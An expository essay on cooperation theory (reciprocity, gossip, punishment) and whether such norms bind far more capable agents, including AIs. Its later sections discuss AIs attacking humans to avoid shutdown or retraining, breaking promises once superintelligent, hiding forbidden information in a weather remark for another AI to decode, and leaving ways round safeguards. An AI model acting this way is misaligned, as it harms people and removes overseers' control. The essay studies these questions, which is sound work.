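# Whether reputation, gossip and punishment still hold highly capable agents to norms

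## How reputation, gossip and punishment hold people to norms

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and back with approval or sanctions. Examples include waiting one's turn in a queue and returning a borrowed tool. Neighbours, colleagues and relatives, more than the police, enforce such norms by remembering who broke them, talking about it, confronting the offender, or dealing with somebody else next time. Many people also feel bad when they break one.

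Reputation, gossip and punishment developed among people who were about equally able to watch, hurt and do without one another. Whether they still work on a highly capable agent is disputed. Such an agent, human or artificial, can evade observation, resist sanctions or do without partners much better than those around it. Understanding the dispute requires the theory of how reputation, gossip and punishment work on ordinary people, which starts from the question of why anyone cooperates at all.

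### The puzzle of cooperation

In the donation game, a player can give up c points to give another player a larger benefit of b points. Suppose c is 1, b is 3, and two players each decide whether to help the other. If both help, each gains 3 and loses 1, which leaves 2. If neither helps, both get 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gets 3. Each player does one point better by refusing, whatever the other does (3 against 2, or 0 against −1), but two players who refuse do worse than two who help. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* describes the game as a classical example of a social dilemma.

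Helpers still do worse than defectors when the game is played across a population. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) compares their average payoffs when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose six people in a group of eleven always help and five never do. Five of a helper's ten possible partners are also helpers, so a helper's average payoff is 3 × 5/10 − 1 = 0.5. Six of a defector's ten possible partners are helpers, and the defector gives up nothing, so a defector's average payoff is 3 × 6/10 = 1.8. If successful behaviour spreads, by inheritance or imitation, defectors take over and the average payoff falls to 0, whereas it would be 2 if everyone helped. Nowak concludes that selection alone works against cooperation and that some further mechanism is needed to reverse this.

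The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each member gains by keeping money back, but all gain if all contribute. Suppose six people have 10 coins each, and an experimenter triples whatever they put into a common pool and splits the result equally. Each coin a person contributes returns only half a coin to that person. If everyone contributes everything, each leaves with 30. If one person contributes nothing, that person leaves with 35 and the other five with 25. If nobody contributes, each leaves with the original 10. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* gives paying for public television and preserving the natural environment as real examples.

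### Direct and indirect reciprocity

The oldest answer is that people meet again and can help those who have helped them before, which is called direct reciprocity. Its best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, helps in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If w is the probability of another round between the same two players, they can expect to play 1/(1 − w) rounds in all. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 per round, while a defector who meets tit-for-tat earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Helping therefore earns more than defecting when 2/(1 − w) is greater than 3, that is, when w is above one third. Nowak's general rule is that w must exceed c/b.

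Tit-for-tat cannot correct a mistake, since one accidental refusal sets off a long run of retaliation. More forgiving strategies do better when mistakes happen. Players who know which round is the last have a reason to cheat in it, and then in the round before, and so on back to the start. *How Populations Cohere* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2007) also points out that cooperation is harder to sustain when players value later rewards less than present ones. In the paper's simulations, cooperation is never permanent, because unconditional helpers replace forgiving players and defectors then exploit the helpers.

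Still, laboratory experiments support the basic prediction well. *Human cooperation* (Rand and Nowak, 2013) reviews half a century of experiments and reports that people usually learn to cooperate more when another round with the same partner is more likely. However, direct reciprocity works poorly in groups. As *When Punishment Pays* explains, a member of a public goods group who stops contributing to retaliate against one free rider also harms everyone else in the group.

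People also do much for others who are unlikely to return the help, such as giving directions to strangers and donating to charities. Indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who are known to have helped others, covers these cases. It depends on reputation, which is what others believe about an agent's past conduct and use in deciding how to treat it. Nowak likens direct reciprocity to barter and reputation to money, because a good name earned by helping one person can lead another to help in return.

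Indirect reciprocity depends on the probability q that people know a partner's reputation. In Nowak's model, a cooperator helps unless the partner's reputation marks a defector, and a defector never helps. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator among cooperators earns b − c, or 2. A defector among cooperators gets help only from those who do not know its record, so it earns b(1 − q), or 3(1 − q). The cooperator earns more when q is above one third. At q = 0.5 the defector earns only 1.5, but at q = 0.2 it earns 2.4, more than the cooperator. In general, indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if q exceeds c/b, a rule of the same form as before.

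One third is a minimum. A q above it guarantees only that an established population of cooperators can resist a few defectors. Nowak gives a stricter condition for cooperators to do better in a population split evenly between the two types, and with these numbers it requires q to be above one half. The minimum also rises with the cost of helping. If c rose to 2 while b stayed at 3, it would be two thirds. Nowak and Sigmund write that indirect reciprocity "has no chance" where most encounters are anonymous and nobody can look up anybody's record.

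A reputation system also needs a way of keeping score. In the simplest one, image scoring, a player's score rises with each act of help and falls with each refusal. Wedekind and Milinski tested this with human participants and found that they gave more readily to partners with high scores, as described in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021).

Under image scoring, anyone who refuses to help loses standing, even if the person they refuse is a known cheat. Theorists therefore divide a norm into an action rule for how to treat people with good and bad reputations, and an assessment rule for how each action changes the actor's own reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* sets out this division. Under the eight assessment rules that Takács and colleagues list as the most robust, a person in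 good standing who refuses to help a cheat stays in good standing.

### Gossip

People see only a small part of what others do and learn the rest through gossip, the passing on of evaluations of an absent party. If ten people each witness a different tenth of a newcomer's dealings and tell each other what they saw, all ten know the whole record. In the model, gossip raises q without anyone having to watch more. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes direct reciprocity, which needs only an individual's memory of a partner, from indirect reciprocity, which draws on the collective memory of a group.

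*Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that sampled gossip in a Dutch community over ten days. Most of the gossip would have helped a listener judge how trustworthy, warm, competent or dominant the absent person was. The paper also cites field studies of Californian cattle ranchers and college rowing teams. In both, gossip was often about people who had let the group down.

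Giardini and colleagues are more critical of the models, which typically assume that people can remember everyone's record, that everyone has the same records, and that hearsay is as reliable as direct observation. Real gossip is incomplete and sometimes malicious. In the formula, q is the chance of knowing a person's reputation roughly correctly, which is harder than having heard something about them.

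### Punishment, and who pays for it

Refusing future help is slow, and in a group it also hurts members who cooperated. Peer punishment, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce that of someone who broke a norm, can single out the offender. In the earlier example of six people with 10 coins each, imagine that each contributor can spend 1 coin to take 3 from a free rider. Holding back brought the free rider 35 coins instead of 30, a gain of 5. Two punishers would take away 6, leaving the free rider worse off than if they had contributed.

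Only two of the five contributors need to punish, and each would rather be one of the three who keep their coin. If too many hold back, free riding becomes profitable again. Price et al. (2002) point out that punishment is itself a public good and that each person has an incentive to leave it to others. Economists and biologists use the term "second-order free riders" for people who contribute but do not punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how these people do better than punishers and gradually displace them, until too few punishers remain and the original free riders return.

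Monitoring has the same weakness, because watching people and judging them accurately takes effort that some will leave to others. In *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) propose giving these shirkers a bad reputation too, so that people who judge by reputation refuse to help them.

Yet people punish even in one-shot encounters, where the punisher cannot benefit if the offender behaves better later, as Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) note in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. Part of the explanation may be that punishing harms the punisher less than simple models imply. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) object that earlier models had each punisher acting alone, whereas people often punish a free rider together, when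 there are enough of them to make it worthwhile. Punishers may also earn respect or a reputation as people not to cross.

Ostracism, or refusing to deal with someone, is often the punishment that takes the least from the punisher. In the donation game, the punisher loses nothing and keeps the 1 point that helping would have taken. A coalition of Mediterranean merchants in the eleventh century relied on ostracism in its overseas trade. Its members agreed never to hire an agent who had cheated any one of them, and they did not count it as cheating to break an agreement with such an agent. The threat of exclusion is weaker when an agent has a better outside option, meaning what it can obtain without the group's cooperation. Ostracism can also hurt the group if the person it excludes was a productive partner.

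Outside the laboratory, people seem to weigh the consequences for themselves before responding to a norm violation. For *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) asked 257 Dutch participants to report, over two weeks, the norm violations they encountered and how they responded. In the daily reports, participants told someone else about the offence in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. Those with less power than the offender confronted less often and turned to gossip and avoidance instead. The obvious reason is counter-punishment, in which the punished party retaliates against the punisher. These are self-reports from one country, and they do not show how many offenders changed their behaviour.

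Law takes the job of punishing away from individuals. In the experiment in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016), group members first decide how much to contribute to the public good, then whether to give money to a leader, who uses it to punish members of the leader's choice. This is a small model of a state, with the leader in the role of police and courts and the gifts in the role of taxes. Delegating punishment spares individuals the confrontation and much of the risk of revenge. People can still free ride by dodging the tax, so a workable system has to punish those who don't pay for enforcement as well as those who break the rules. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places informal norms and legal systems on one scale of institutions, from decentralised to centralised.

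### Motives that need no audience

Every mechanism so far relies on someone finding out. People also follow norms they have internalised, which they want to keep even when nobody would find out. Guilt makes an offender uncomfortable whether or not anyone else knows, and empathy makes the offender care about the victim's loss. In the donation game, a donor gives up 1 point to give the recipient 3, so helping is worthwhile to a donor who values the recipient's points more than a third as much as their own. The arithmetic is the same as in Nowak's rule for relatives, in which genetic relatedness must exceed c/b.

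Many people cooperate in experiments with anonymous strangers they will never meet again, where neither repetition nor reputation can explain generosity. Rand and Nowak suggest that people learn in daily life, where they meet the same partners again and word gets round, that cooperation benefits them, and that they carry the habit into settings where it does not. They therefore do not take the results as proof of a pure concern for others. Nowak and Sigmund give emotion a larger part, pointing to anger at cheats and the warm glow that follows a good deed. Both accounts can be true of the same person, but they have different implications for an agent with a different history, because an agent that was never observed by others could not have learned the habit in this way.

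### The deterrence condition

One inequality can hold all of this together. It is a summary made for the reader rather than a result from any one of the papers above. An agent complies with a norm when

g ≤ p(s + L) + m

Here g is what the agent gains from a violation, p is the chance that others see the violation and attribute it to the right agent, and s is the sanction that punishers or courts impose. L is the future cooperation the agent loses when partners hear of the violation and turn away, and m is the guilt the agent feels about doing wrong. Only s and L are inside the bracket because, unlike guilt, they depend on discovery. Gossip affects p and L, peer punishment and law affect s, and ostracism affects L.

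Nowak's rule is a special case of this condition. A player who refuses to help in the donation game avoids a loss of 1, so g is 1. Nobody fines the player, but it could lose help worth 3, and p is the chance q that the next partner knows about the refusal. With no guilt, the condition becomes 1 ≤ 3q, so q must be at least one third, as in Nowak's rule.

In a fuller example that leaves out guilt, a violation gains the agent 10 and has an even chance of being discovered. Discovery brings a sanction of 5 and the loss of cooperation worth 25. The expected loss is 0.5 × (5 + 25), or 15, which is more than the gain, so the agent complies. The table varies these values.

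| Change | Expected cost | Does it cover a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.5, s = 5, L = 25, m = 0) | 15 | Yes |
| p falls to 0.2 | 6 | No |
| s falls to 0 | 12.5 | Yes |
| L falls to 5 | 5 | No |
| p falls to 0.2, and m rises to 5 | 11 | Yes |

With these numbers, the group could give up formal punishment and still keep the agent in line, because the agent has so much to lose from being shut out. The result reverses where the fine is large and partners are easy to replace. A modest amount of guilt makes up for a steep drop in the chance of discovery. The condition is also a simplification. People act on their own estimate of p, which may be far from the true value, and the terms are linked, since an offender loses no partners over a fine that nobody hears about.

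An agent that hides its actions lowers p, one that can withstand or avenge punishment lowers s, and one with a good outside option lowers L. The main views on highly capable agents differ over which of these three terms greater capability lowers and how it affects m.

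## The view that the rules bind any agent that profits from them

An agent that feels no guilt can still satisfy the deterrence condition if the sanctions and lost cooperation it expects are large enough. Some writers on AI conclude that norms and law can bind selfish, highly capable agents as well as ordinary people, provided that such agents gain more by following the rules than by breaking them. Their argument depends mainly on L, the future cooperation that an offender loses.

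### Why cheating usually fails

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, starts from human behaviour. He thinks people rarely plot to deceive or rob one another mainly because such plots tend to fail. Societies have developed ways of discouraging and punishing cheats, so the risks outweigh the likely gains. (The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes this and holds that most people simply want to fit in.)

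If Barnett is right, we should expect agents to abandon honesty wherever cheating starts to benefit them. His example is students who have ChatGPT do their schoolwork. It works, and many students do it even though it is dishonest. He expects schools to respond, perhaps by moving written work into supervised rooms without AI tools, so that cheating no longer helps. The example fits his claim about incentives, but schools correct the problem only after cheating has spread. They can survive a few years of worthless homework, but a society might not recover so easily from a much larger violation.

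Barnett then argues that humans adopted property rights, contract law and banks over time because these made it easier to coordinate. The feeling that they ought to respect property and keep contracts came later. He thinks inborn motives are mostly simpler, such as preferring a warm room to a cold one. AIs that face the same coordination problems should therefore have the same reasons to adopt the rules. How far this holds depends on how similar the problems are. People worked out contracts with partners who could cheat them back, and an agent that nobody can cheat has less use for a contract.

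The argument does not depend on AIs being friendly. Barnett imagines one whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities are roughly human, theft or fraud could get it imprisoned or switched off, and then it would make no paperclips. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy or manufacture paperclips openly and end up with more. He makes an exception for agents that value theft or destruction for its own sake, but he expects these to be rare.

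A much stronger AI would have less to fear from the police and less to gain from human workers. Barnett replies that a group's weakness also removes much of the reason to harm it. Hunter-gatherers are easy to harm today, but almost nobody has a motive to, because they do not stand in anyone's way. If they ran the world's major governments, people who hated their policies would have a reason to fight them.

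The comparison leaves out what the weaker group owns. Farmers and states drove many hunter-gatherers off their land because they wanted it. Barnett does consider the related case of wild animals, which people kill as a side effect of clearing forests. He expects humans to fare better than animals because humans can negotiate and make agreements, and might use technology to keep up. He also suggests that AIs may protect weaker agents because each AI could one day be weaker than a newer model.

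### Humans and AIs under present law

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, models the same line of thought as a two-player game between humans and AIs. The AIs in the model have goals that differ from their owners' and can plan around what others will do. They are also "moderately powerful", meaning they have some chance of escaping human control but could lose a fight.

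Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap 40% with the company's, a replacement with an 80% overlap would be worth much more, so the company has a strong reason to shut the first one down or retrain it. Police and courts would back the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, against both the company and everyone who might help it.

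Each player can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. For AIs, it means permanently depriving humans of power. The table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

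If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. If humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same holds for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had ignored each other. This is the same dilemma as in the donation game, with far more at stake. Salib and Goldstein stress that only the order of the payoffs matters. They accept that other assumptions would produce a different game, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

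Threatening an AI with punishment does not help if it already expects humans to shut it down. It has nothing further to lose by misbehaving, so the prospect of sanctions and lost cooperation gives it no added reason not to attack.

In the model, giving the AI a right not to be deleted does not stop humans from exploiting it. Humans who exploit an obedient AI then have to leave it somewhat better off, with 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for the humans. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans keep exploiting it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

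The arrangement is fragile, though. Humans have to give the AI more than 1,000 points to keep it obedient and still have more than 3,000 left for themselves. That would be impossible if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000. Every point the AI receives also comes out of the humans' share, so the AI has reason to doubt that humans will keep sharing.

### How contracts change the payoffs

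Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. The proposal includes property and the right to sue because a contract is worth little to an AI if somebody can confiscate what it earns, or threaten to destroy it unless it accepts bad terms.

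A single trade is a dilemma too, because a buyer who already has the goods would rather not pay, and a seller who already has the money would rather not deliver. A contract changes this because the cheated party can go to court.

| Outcome of one trade | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one keeps it | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
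| Neither keeps it | 1 each | 1 each |

Each trade earns both sides only 3 points, while a successful attack earns 5,000, but the players can trade repeatedly and an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, both sides have more than 5,000 points. The combined game then looks like this, again with the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
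| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Under the new rights, the AI and humans each do best by trading if they expect the other to trade. An AI that attacks now loses all future trade, which gives the deterrence condition an L where there was none before.

How safe this is depends on how much the players value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but that is true only if the players are very patient. Suppose there is a probability w of another trade after each one, as in direct reciprocity. The expected value of trading is then 3/(1 − w), which exceeds the 5,000 points from attacking only if w is above 0.9994. If each trade has a one in a thousand chance of being the last, trading is worth 3,000 points and attacking is worth more. Larger gains from each trade would make up for this, since 30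 points per trade with the same w gives 30,000.

Trust is a problem even when trade is worth more. A player who expects an attack still does better by attacking, for 1,000, than by trading, for nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the new game is a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual attack are both stable and each side wants to do what the other does. The matrix also shows how confident each side needs to be. If trade is worth R in total and q is the chance that the other side will trade, then trading is better when

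q > 1,000/(R − 4,000)

After 1,667 trades, R is just above 5,000, and each side must be about 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. The required confidence falls to 50% when R is 6,000 and to 9% when R is 15,000. Peace can therefore survive ordinary suspicion only if trade is worth much more than attack, which Salib and Goldstein expect it to be.

They support the general idea with studies of people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade gives people a stake in peace, but neither study involved a party that could have overpowered the other with little loss to itself.

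### Who enforces the contracts

Rights can change incentives only if someone enforces them. Salib and Goldstein therefore reject the most direct contract, a promise by humans and AIs not to attack each other. If the AIs broke the promise and won, there would be no courts left to hear a case and perhaps no one left to bring one.

Proponents of this view reply that courts can still enforce small contracts. A court can order a buyer to pay for a vaccine, because neither side gains enough from breaking one contract to make war on the court. The larger peace doesn't need a court to enforce it, because each side keeps it to avoid losing a long series of profitable trades.

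In a single trade, an agent gets 3 for keeping the bargain. Cheating an honest partner brings 5 if no court steps in and 2 if one does. The gain from cheating is 2 and the penalty is 3, so courts must remedy at least two in three breaches to remove the incentive to cheat. The published figures assume that they remedy every breach. In the model, an AI that could hide most of its breaches would cheat and keep trading.

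Salib and Goldstein propose ways to make breaches easier to find. AIs might have to log what they use their computing power for and disclose information to regulators, as public companies do. They would have no general right to privacy, and no right to copy themselves or improve their own abilities without oversight. An AI with property also has something to lose, so it could be fined or banned from particular markets. Fines would have to reflect how far a violation moved the AI towards being ungovernable, since the violation might not have done any harm yet.

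It is also uncertain whether human judges and police would side with an AI against other humans. Some scholars of international relations doubt that law constrains states, since no one stands above them to enforce it. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes through informal norms and reputation, with little help from law. Salib and Goldstein reply that judges, police and companies inside a country mostly follow the law, and that informal norms work less well among strangers in a large economy. Even if law could not change anyone's payoffs, granting AIs rights would signal that humans meant to trade, and in a stag hunt that signal makes trade more likely.

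None of this protects humans from an AI that could defeat them with almost no losses. Salib and Goldstein call such systems "high power" and say that rights would make no difference to them. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to reach that point. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more.

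The same calculation leaves humans with less when the sides are unequal. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, they could expect about 94% of the total by fighting. Peace would still be possible, but humans might have to live on the remaining 6%. Barnett accepts that strong AIs might extort concessions in this way. He thinks humans could still be better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would add so much to the total.

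People and AIs might keep trading even if the AIs did everything better. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour gives up $500 by doing it. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even if the accountant is slower. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers and save the chips for more valuable work. But an AI short of energy, which people also need to stay alive, would have a reason to take the energy instead of trading. Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails in this case.

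### Law among the AIs themselves

If AIs outgrew human courts, they might still need law to deal with one another. In the blog post *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should care more about sharing a workable law with future robots than about giving them the right values. He asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not fear for their lives or property. They would care much less about how the inhabitants answered a values survey.

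Hanson applies this to two periods. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want able and law-abiding robots as trading partners. Later, humans will have few skills to sell and will resemble retired people living abroad on their savings. They will then need the robots to respect their property, and Hanson thinks this respect could last if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. Presumably, robots that began seizing property from humans would give one another reason to worry about their own.

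*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response by a writer who at first doubted Hanson and later partly agreed with him, argues that a strong agent would appear to gain by taking a human's property if its value, minus the cost of taking it, is greater than the value of anything the human might produce with it. For example, suppose the property is worth 100, taking it costs 30 and the human would produce 50 with it. The agent gains 70 by stealing and loses 50, so it is better off stealing. If the theft also reduced the agent's own legal security by 40, it would gain only 30 and would be better off not stealing.

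The damage would be smaller if AIs could agree that the law protected them and not humans. In a human case that Salib and Goldstein mention, Portuguese inquisitors singled out the wealthiest Jewish merchants because they could extort the most from them, and the Inquisition took everything its victims owned. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, since they could not recover a loan from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned. Hanson's argument predicts this wider harm to trade, but the harm did not protect the victims. The inquisitors gained from the seizures while other people bore much of the cost.

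Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter by Miller, Duettmann and Peterson, describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists. No one person knows how to make most of what people use, but specialists with different goals get it made by asking and paying one another. The authors consider this order broadly aligned with human interests because people can turn down exchanges that would leave them worse off. They look for safety in having many participants, and would rather admit AIs to this order than build a single AI to run the world with the right values.

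An AI in such an order would depend on others as people do. As long as it is small, it has an interest in upholding the rules that let it draw on everyone else's work, and the others can restrain it. Proponents compare this with the US Constitution, which divides power among institutions with conflicting aims so that none has to be trustworthy. But the argument covers only agents that stay small. An agent or coalition large enough to do without the rest would have much less reason to uphold the rules.

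The Foresight Institute chapter also raises a problem for its own proposal. Human cooperation works partly because shame discourages people from breaking rules, and partly because people are bad at hiding shame and other emotions. The chapter calls the prospect of purely self-interested agents with an unlimited ability to fake "frightening". It describes an early experiment in which one AI hid forbidden inside information about a company in a remark about the weather, and a second AI decoded it. An agent that fakes well enough could keep its gains from cheating without losing its trading partners.

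## The view that enforcement fails against a much stronger agent

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights for AIs would not protect humans from a system that could defeat them with almost no losses. More pessimistic writers expect companies to build such systems and think other kinds of enforcement would also fail against them. In their view, punishment and lost cooperation restrain an agent only if others can hurt it or if it needs them. Philosophers had long made the same point about people.

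### Hobbes and Hume on equality

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". He thinks people are even closer in practical wisdom, because it comes from experience and everyone gains experience at about the same rate. So nobody is safe, and two people who want the same thing become enemies, each with a reason to strike first in case the other does. Fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life then give everyone a reason to make peace, in which each person gives up some liberty on condition that the others do the same.

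Hobbes does not think promises alone keep this peace. He writes that nothing is easier to break than a man's word, and that promises bind people only because they fear the consequences of breaking them. In the deterrence condition, he relies on the sanction, s, and the lost cooperation, L, and gives almost no weight to guilt, m.

In a later chapter of the same book, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes considers what would happen without equality. He argues that people set up governments because none of them could rule all the others by force. A man with "Power Irresistible" would have had no reason to join the agreement and could have ruled everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes uses this argument to explain God's authority, which he derives from God's power and not from people's gratitude for having been created. He did not think any human was that strong, but his reasoning would apply to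 anyone who was.

David Hume reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). By justice he means mainly respect for property and promises, and he argues that people value it only because it is useful. If nature supplied everyone with everything they wanted, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for grabbing whatever floats.

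Hume then imagines creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans feel their resentment. He thinks common humanity would oblige people to treat them gently, but that people would owe them no justice, and that they would keep their possessions only as long as people let them. Society, he writes, "supposes a degree of equality".

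He also imagines people who could each survive and have children alone. They would have no use for justice either, because they would gain nothing from one another's restraint. In modern terms, each would have an outside option as good as anything the group could offer.

An agent that is both too strong to punish and able to do without everyone else has an s of zero and an L of zero. The deterrence condition then becomes

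g ≤ m

The chance of discovery, p, no longer affects the calculation. Suppose the agent gains 10 from a violation and feels no guilt. Even if its victims discover every violation, it still expects to lose nothing. Better monitoring and more accurate gossip make no difference, and the victims depend entirely on whether the agent wants to treat them well.

Hume's examples suggest that this is unreliable. He writes that Europeans' superiority over the people he calls "Indians" tempted the Europeans to imagine themselves in the position of the stronger species, and they abandoned humanity as well as justice. He is more hopeful about women. Men in many countries treated women as little better than slaves and were strong enough to continue doing so, but women could usually win over individual men and break up the alliance against them. A weaker group may therefore have some protection if it has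 friends among the stronger.

### Honour as an evolved shortcut

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), apply the argument to AI in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*. They imagine a young AI that doesn't care what humans want but that humans could still shut down. Humans offer to let it grow into a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, if it promises to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break the promise once it is strong enough.

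A person might keep such a promise out of honour, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain as a by-product of reputation. The benefits of a good name come much later, and natural selection can't easily produce genes that make people honest only when their reputation is at stake. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve, so people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them, and occasionally even choose death over dishonour.

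An AI that needed a good reputation could work out when honesty would help it and be honest only then, so it would not need a general distaste for dishonesty. Evolution gave humans that distaste as a shortcut, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training, which gradually adjusts an AI's internal numbers to improve its performance, would find the same one. If training did produce some preference about promises, they expect it would be distorted. They compare it to the human taste for ice cream, which grew out of appetites that once helped people survive and reproduce but no longer serves that purpose well.

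This explains how a capable agent could do without honour, but not whether training will produce such agents. Human honesty evolved without anyone aiming for it, whereas AI developers can reward honesty directly and train their systems on a vast amount of writing by people who value it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They expect the habit to fail in a superintelligence, which they regard as a different person from the AI that made the promise. They point out that most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at the age of four. The analogy shows how a sincere promise could lapse, but not how likely that is.

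### Promises that nobody can check

An AI without honour would need a practical reason to keep its word. Expecting to deal with the same party again can provide one, because that party could retaliate later. This reason disappears in the last round of a repeated game, when no retaliation can follow, and it disappears in the same way once the AI is too strong for anyone to retaliate against.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a case in which a company could not rely on an AI to bind itself in advance, even though both sides badly want a deal. The company and its AI know that a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy them both. An honest agreement would save them. But even if the AI could commit itself, the company could not tell a real commitment from a lie. The AI might also be sincere but wrong about what it would do when it was far more intelligent.

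They compare the company to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so if the buyer can't tell them apart, buying is worthwhile only when more than 80% of the cars on offer work. Even in a town where most sales are honest, sellers may cheat this buyer, because they can see who knows about cars. Suppose a working car costs the seller $5,000 and a broken one costs nothing. A mechanic will buy only the working car, so the seller makes $3,000 by being honest and nothing by trying to cheat. With a buyer who can't tell the difference, the same seller makes $8,000 by selling a broken car instead of $3,000 by selling a working one, and so cheats.

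Yudkowsky and Soares think most capable AIs would resemble this seller. They would keep promises to those who could tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers, which humans could not do. An AI could offer people tools for inspecting its mind, but people would then have to judge whether the tools worked. It could also help people build safeguards, but an AI clever enough to design good ones could leave a way round them.

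A promise would bind the AI only if humans could predict what it would do as a superintelligence and would refuse to release it if it was going to cheat. If they would have released it anyway, it gains nothing by keeping its word. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a prediction is possible in principle but far beyond present knowledge. Anyone who understood AI minds well enough to make it might not need the bargain, since they could use the same knowledge to build an AI that wanted to help.

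### How FairBots bind each other

The difficulty is reading the other party's mind, which AIs might do better than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the donation game. Each of two prisoners can stay silent or inform on the other, and the standard advice is to inform, even though both would be better off if neither did.

Now suppose that each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. Staying silent counts as cooperating and informing counts as defecting. The simplest safe way to cooperate is to submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, neither can do better by switching to another program. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, this arrangement is very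 fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, the programs no longer match and both defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs.

FairBot, a program from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), avoids this problem. It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. If the system of arithmetic behind the proofs is sound, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

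Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If there were a proof of P, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. This follows from the code, so the proof system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that a system that can prove such a sentence can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

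The two FairBots need not share any code, and they can be written in different programming languages and even use different proof systems. The 2014 paper also describes a harsher program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows how FairBot and PrudentBot each respond to four opponents.

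| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |

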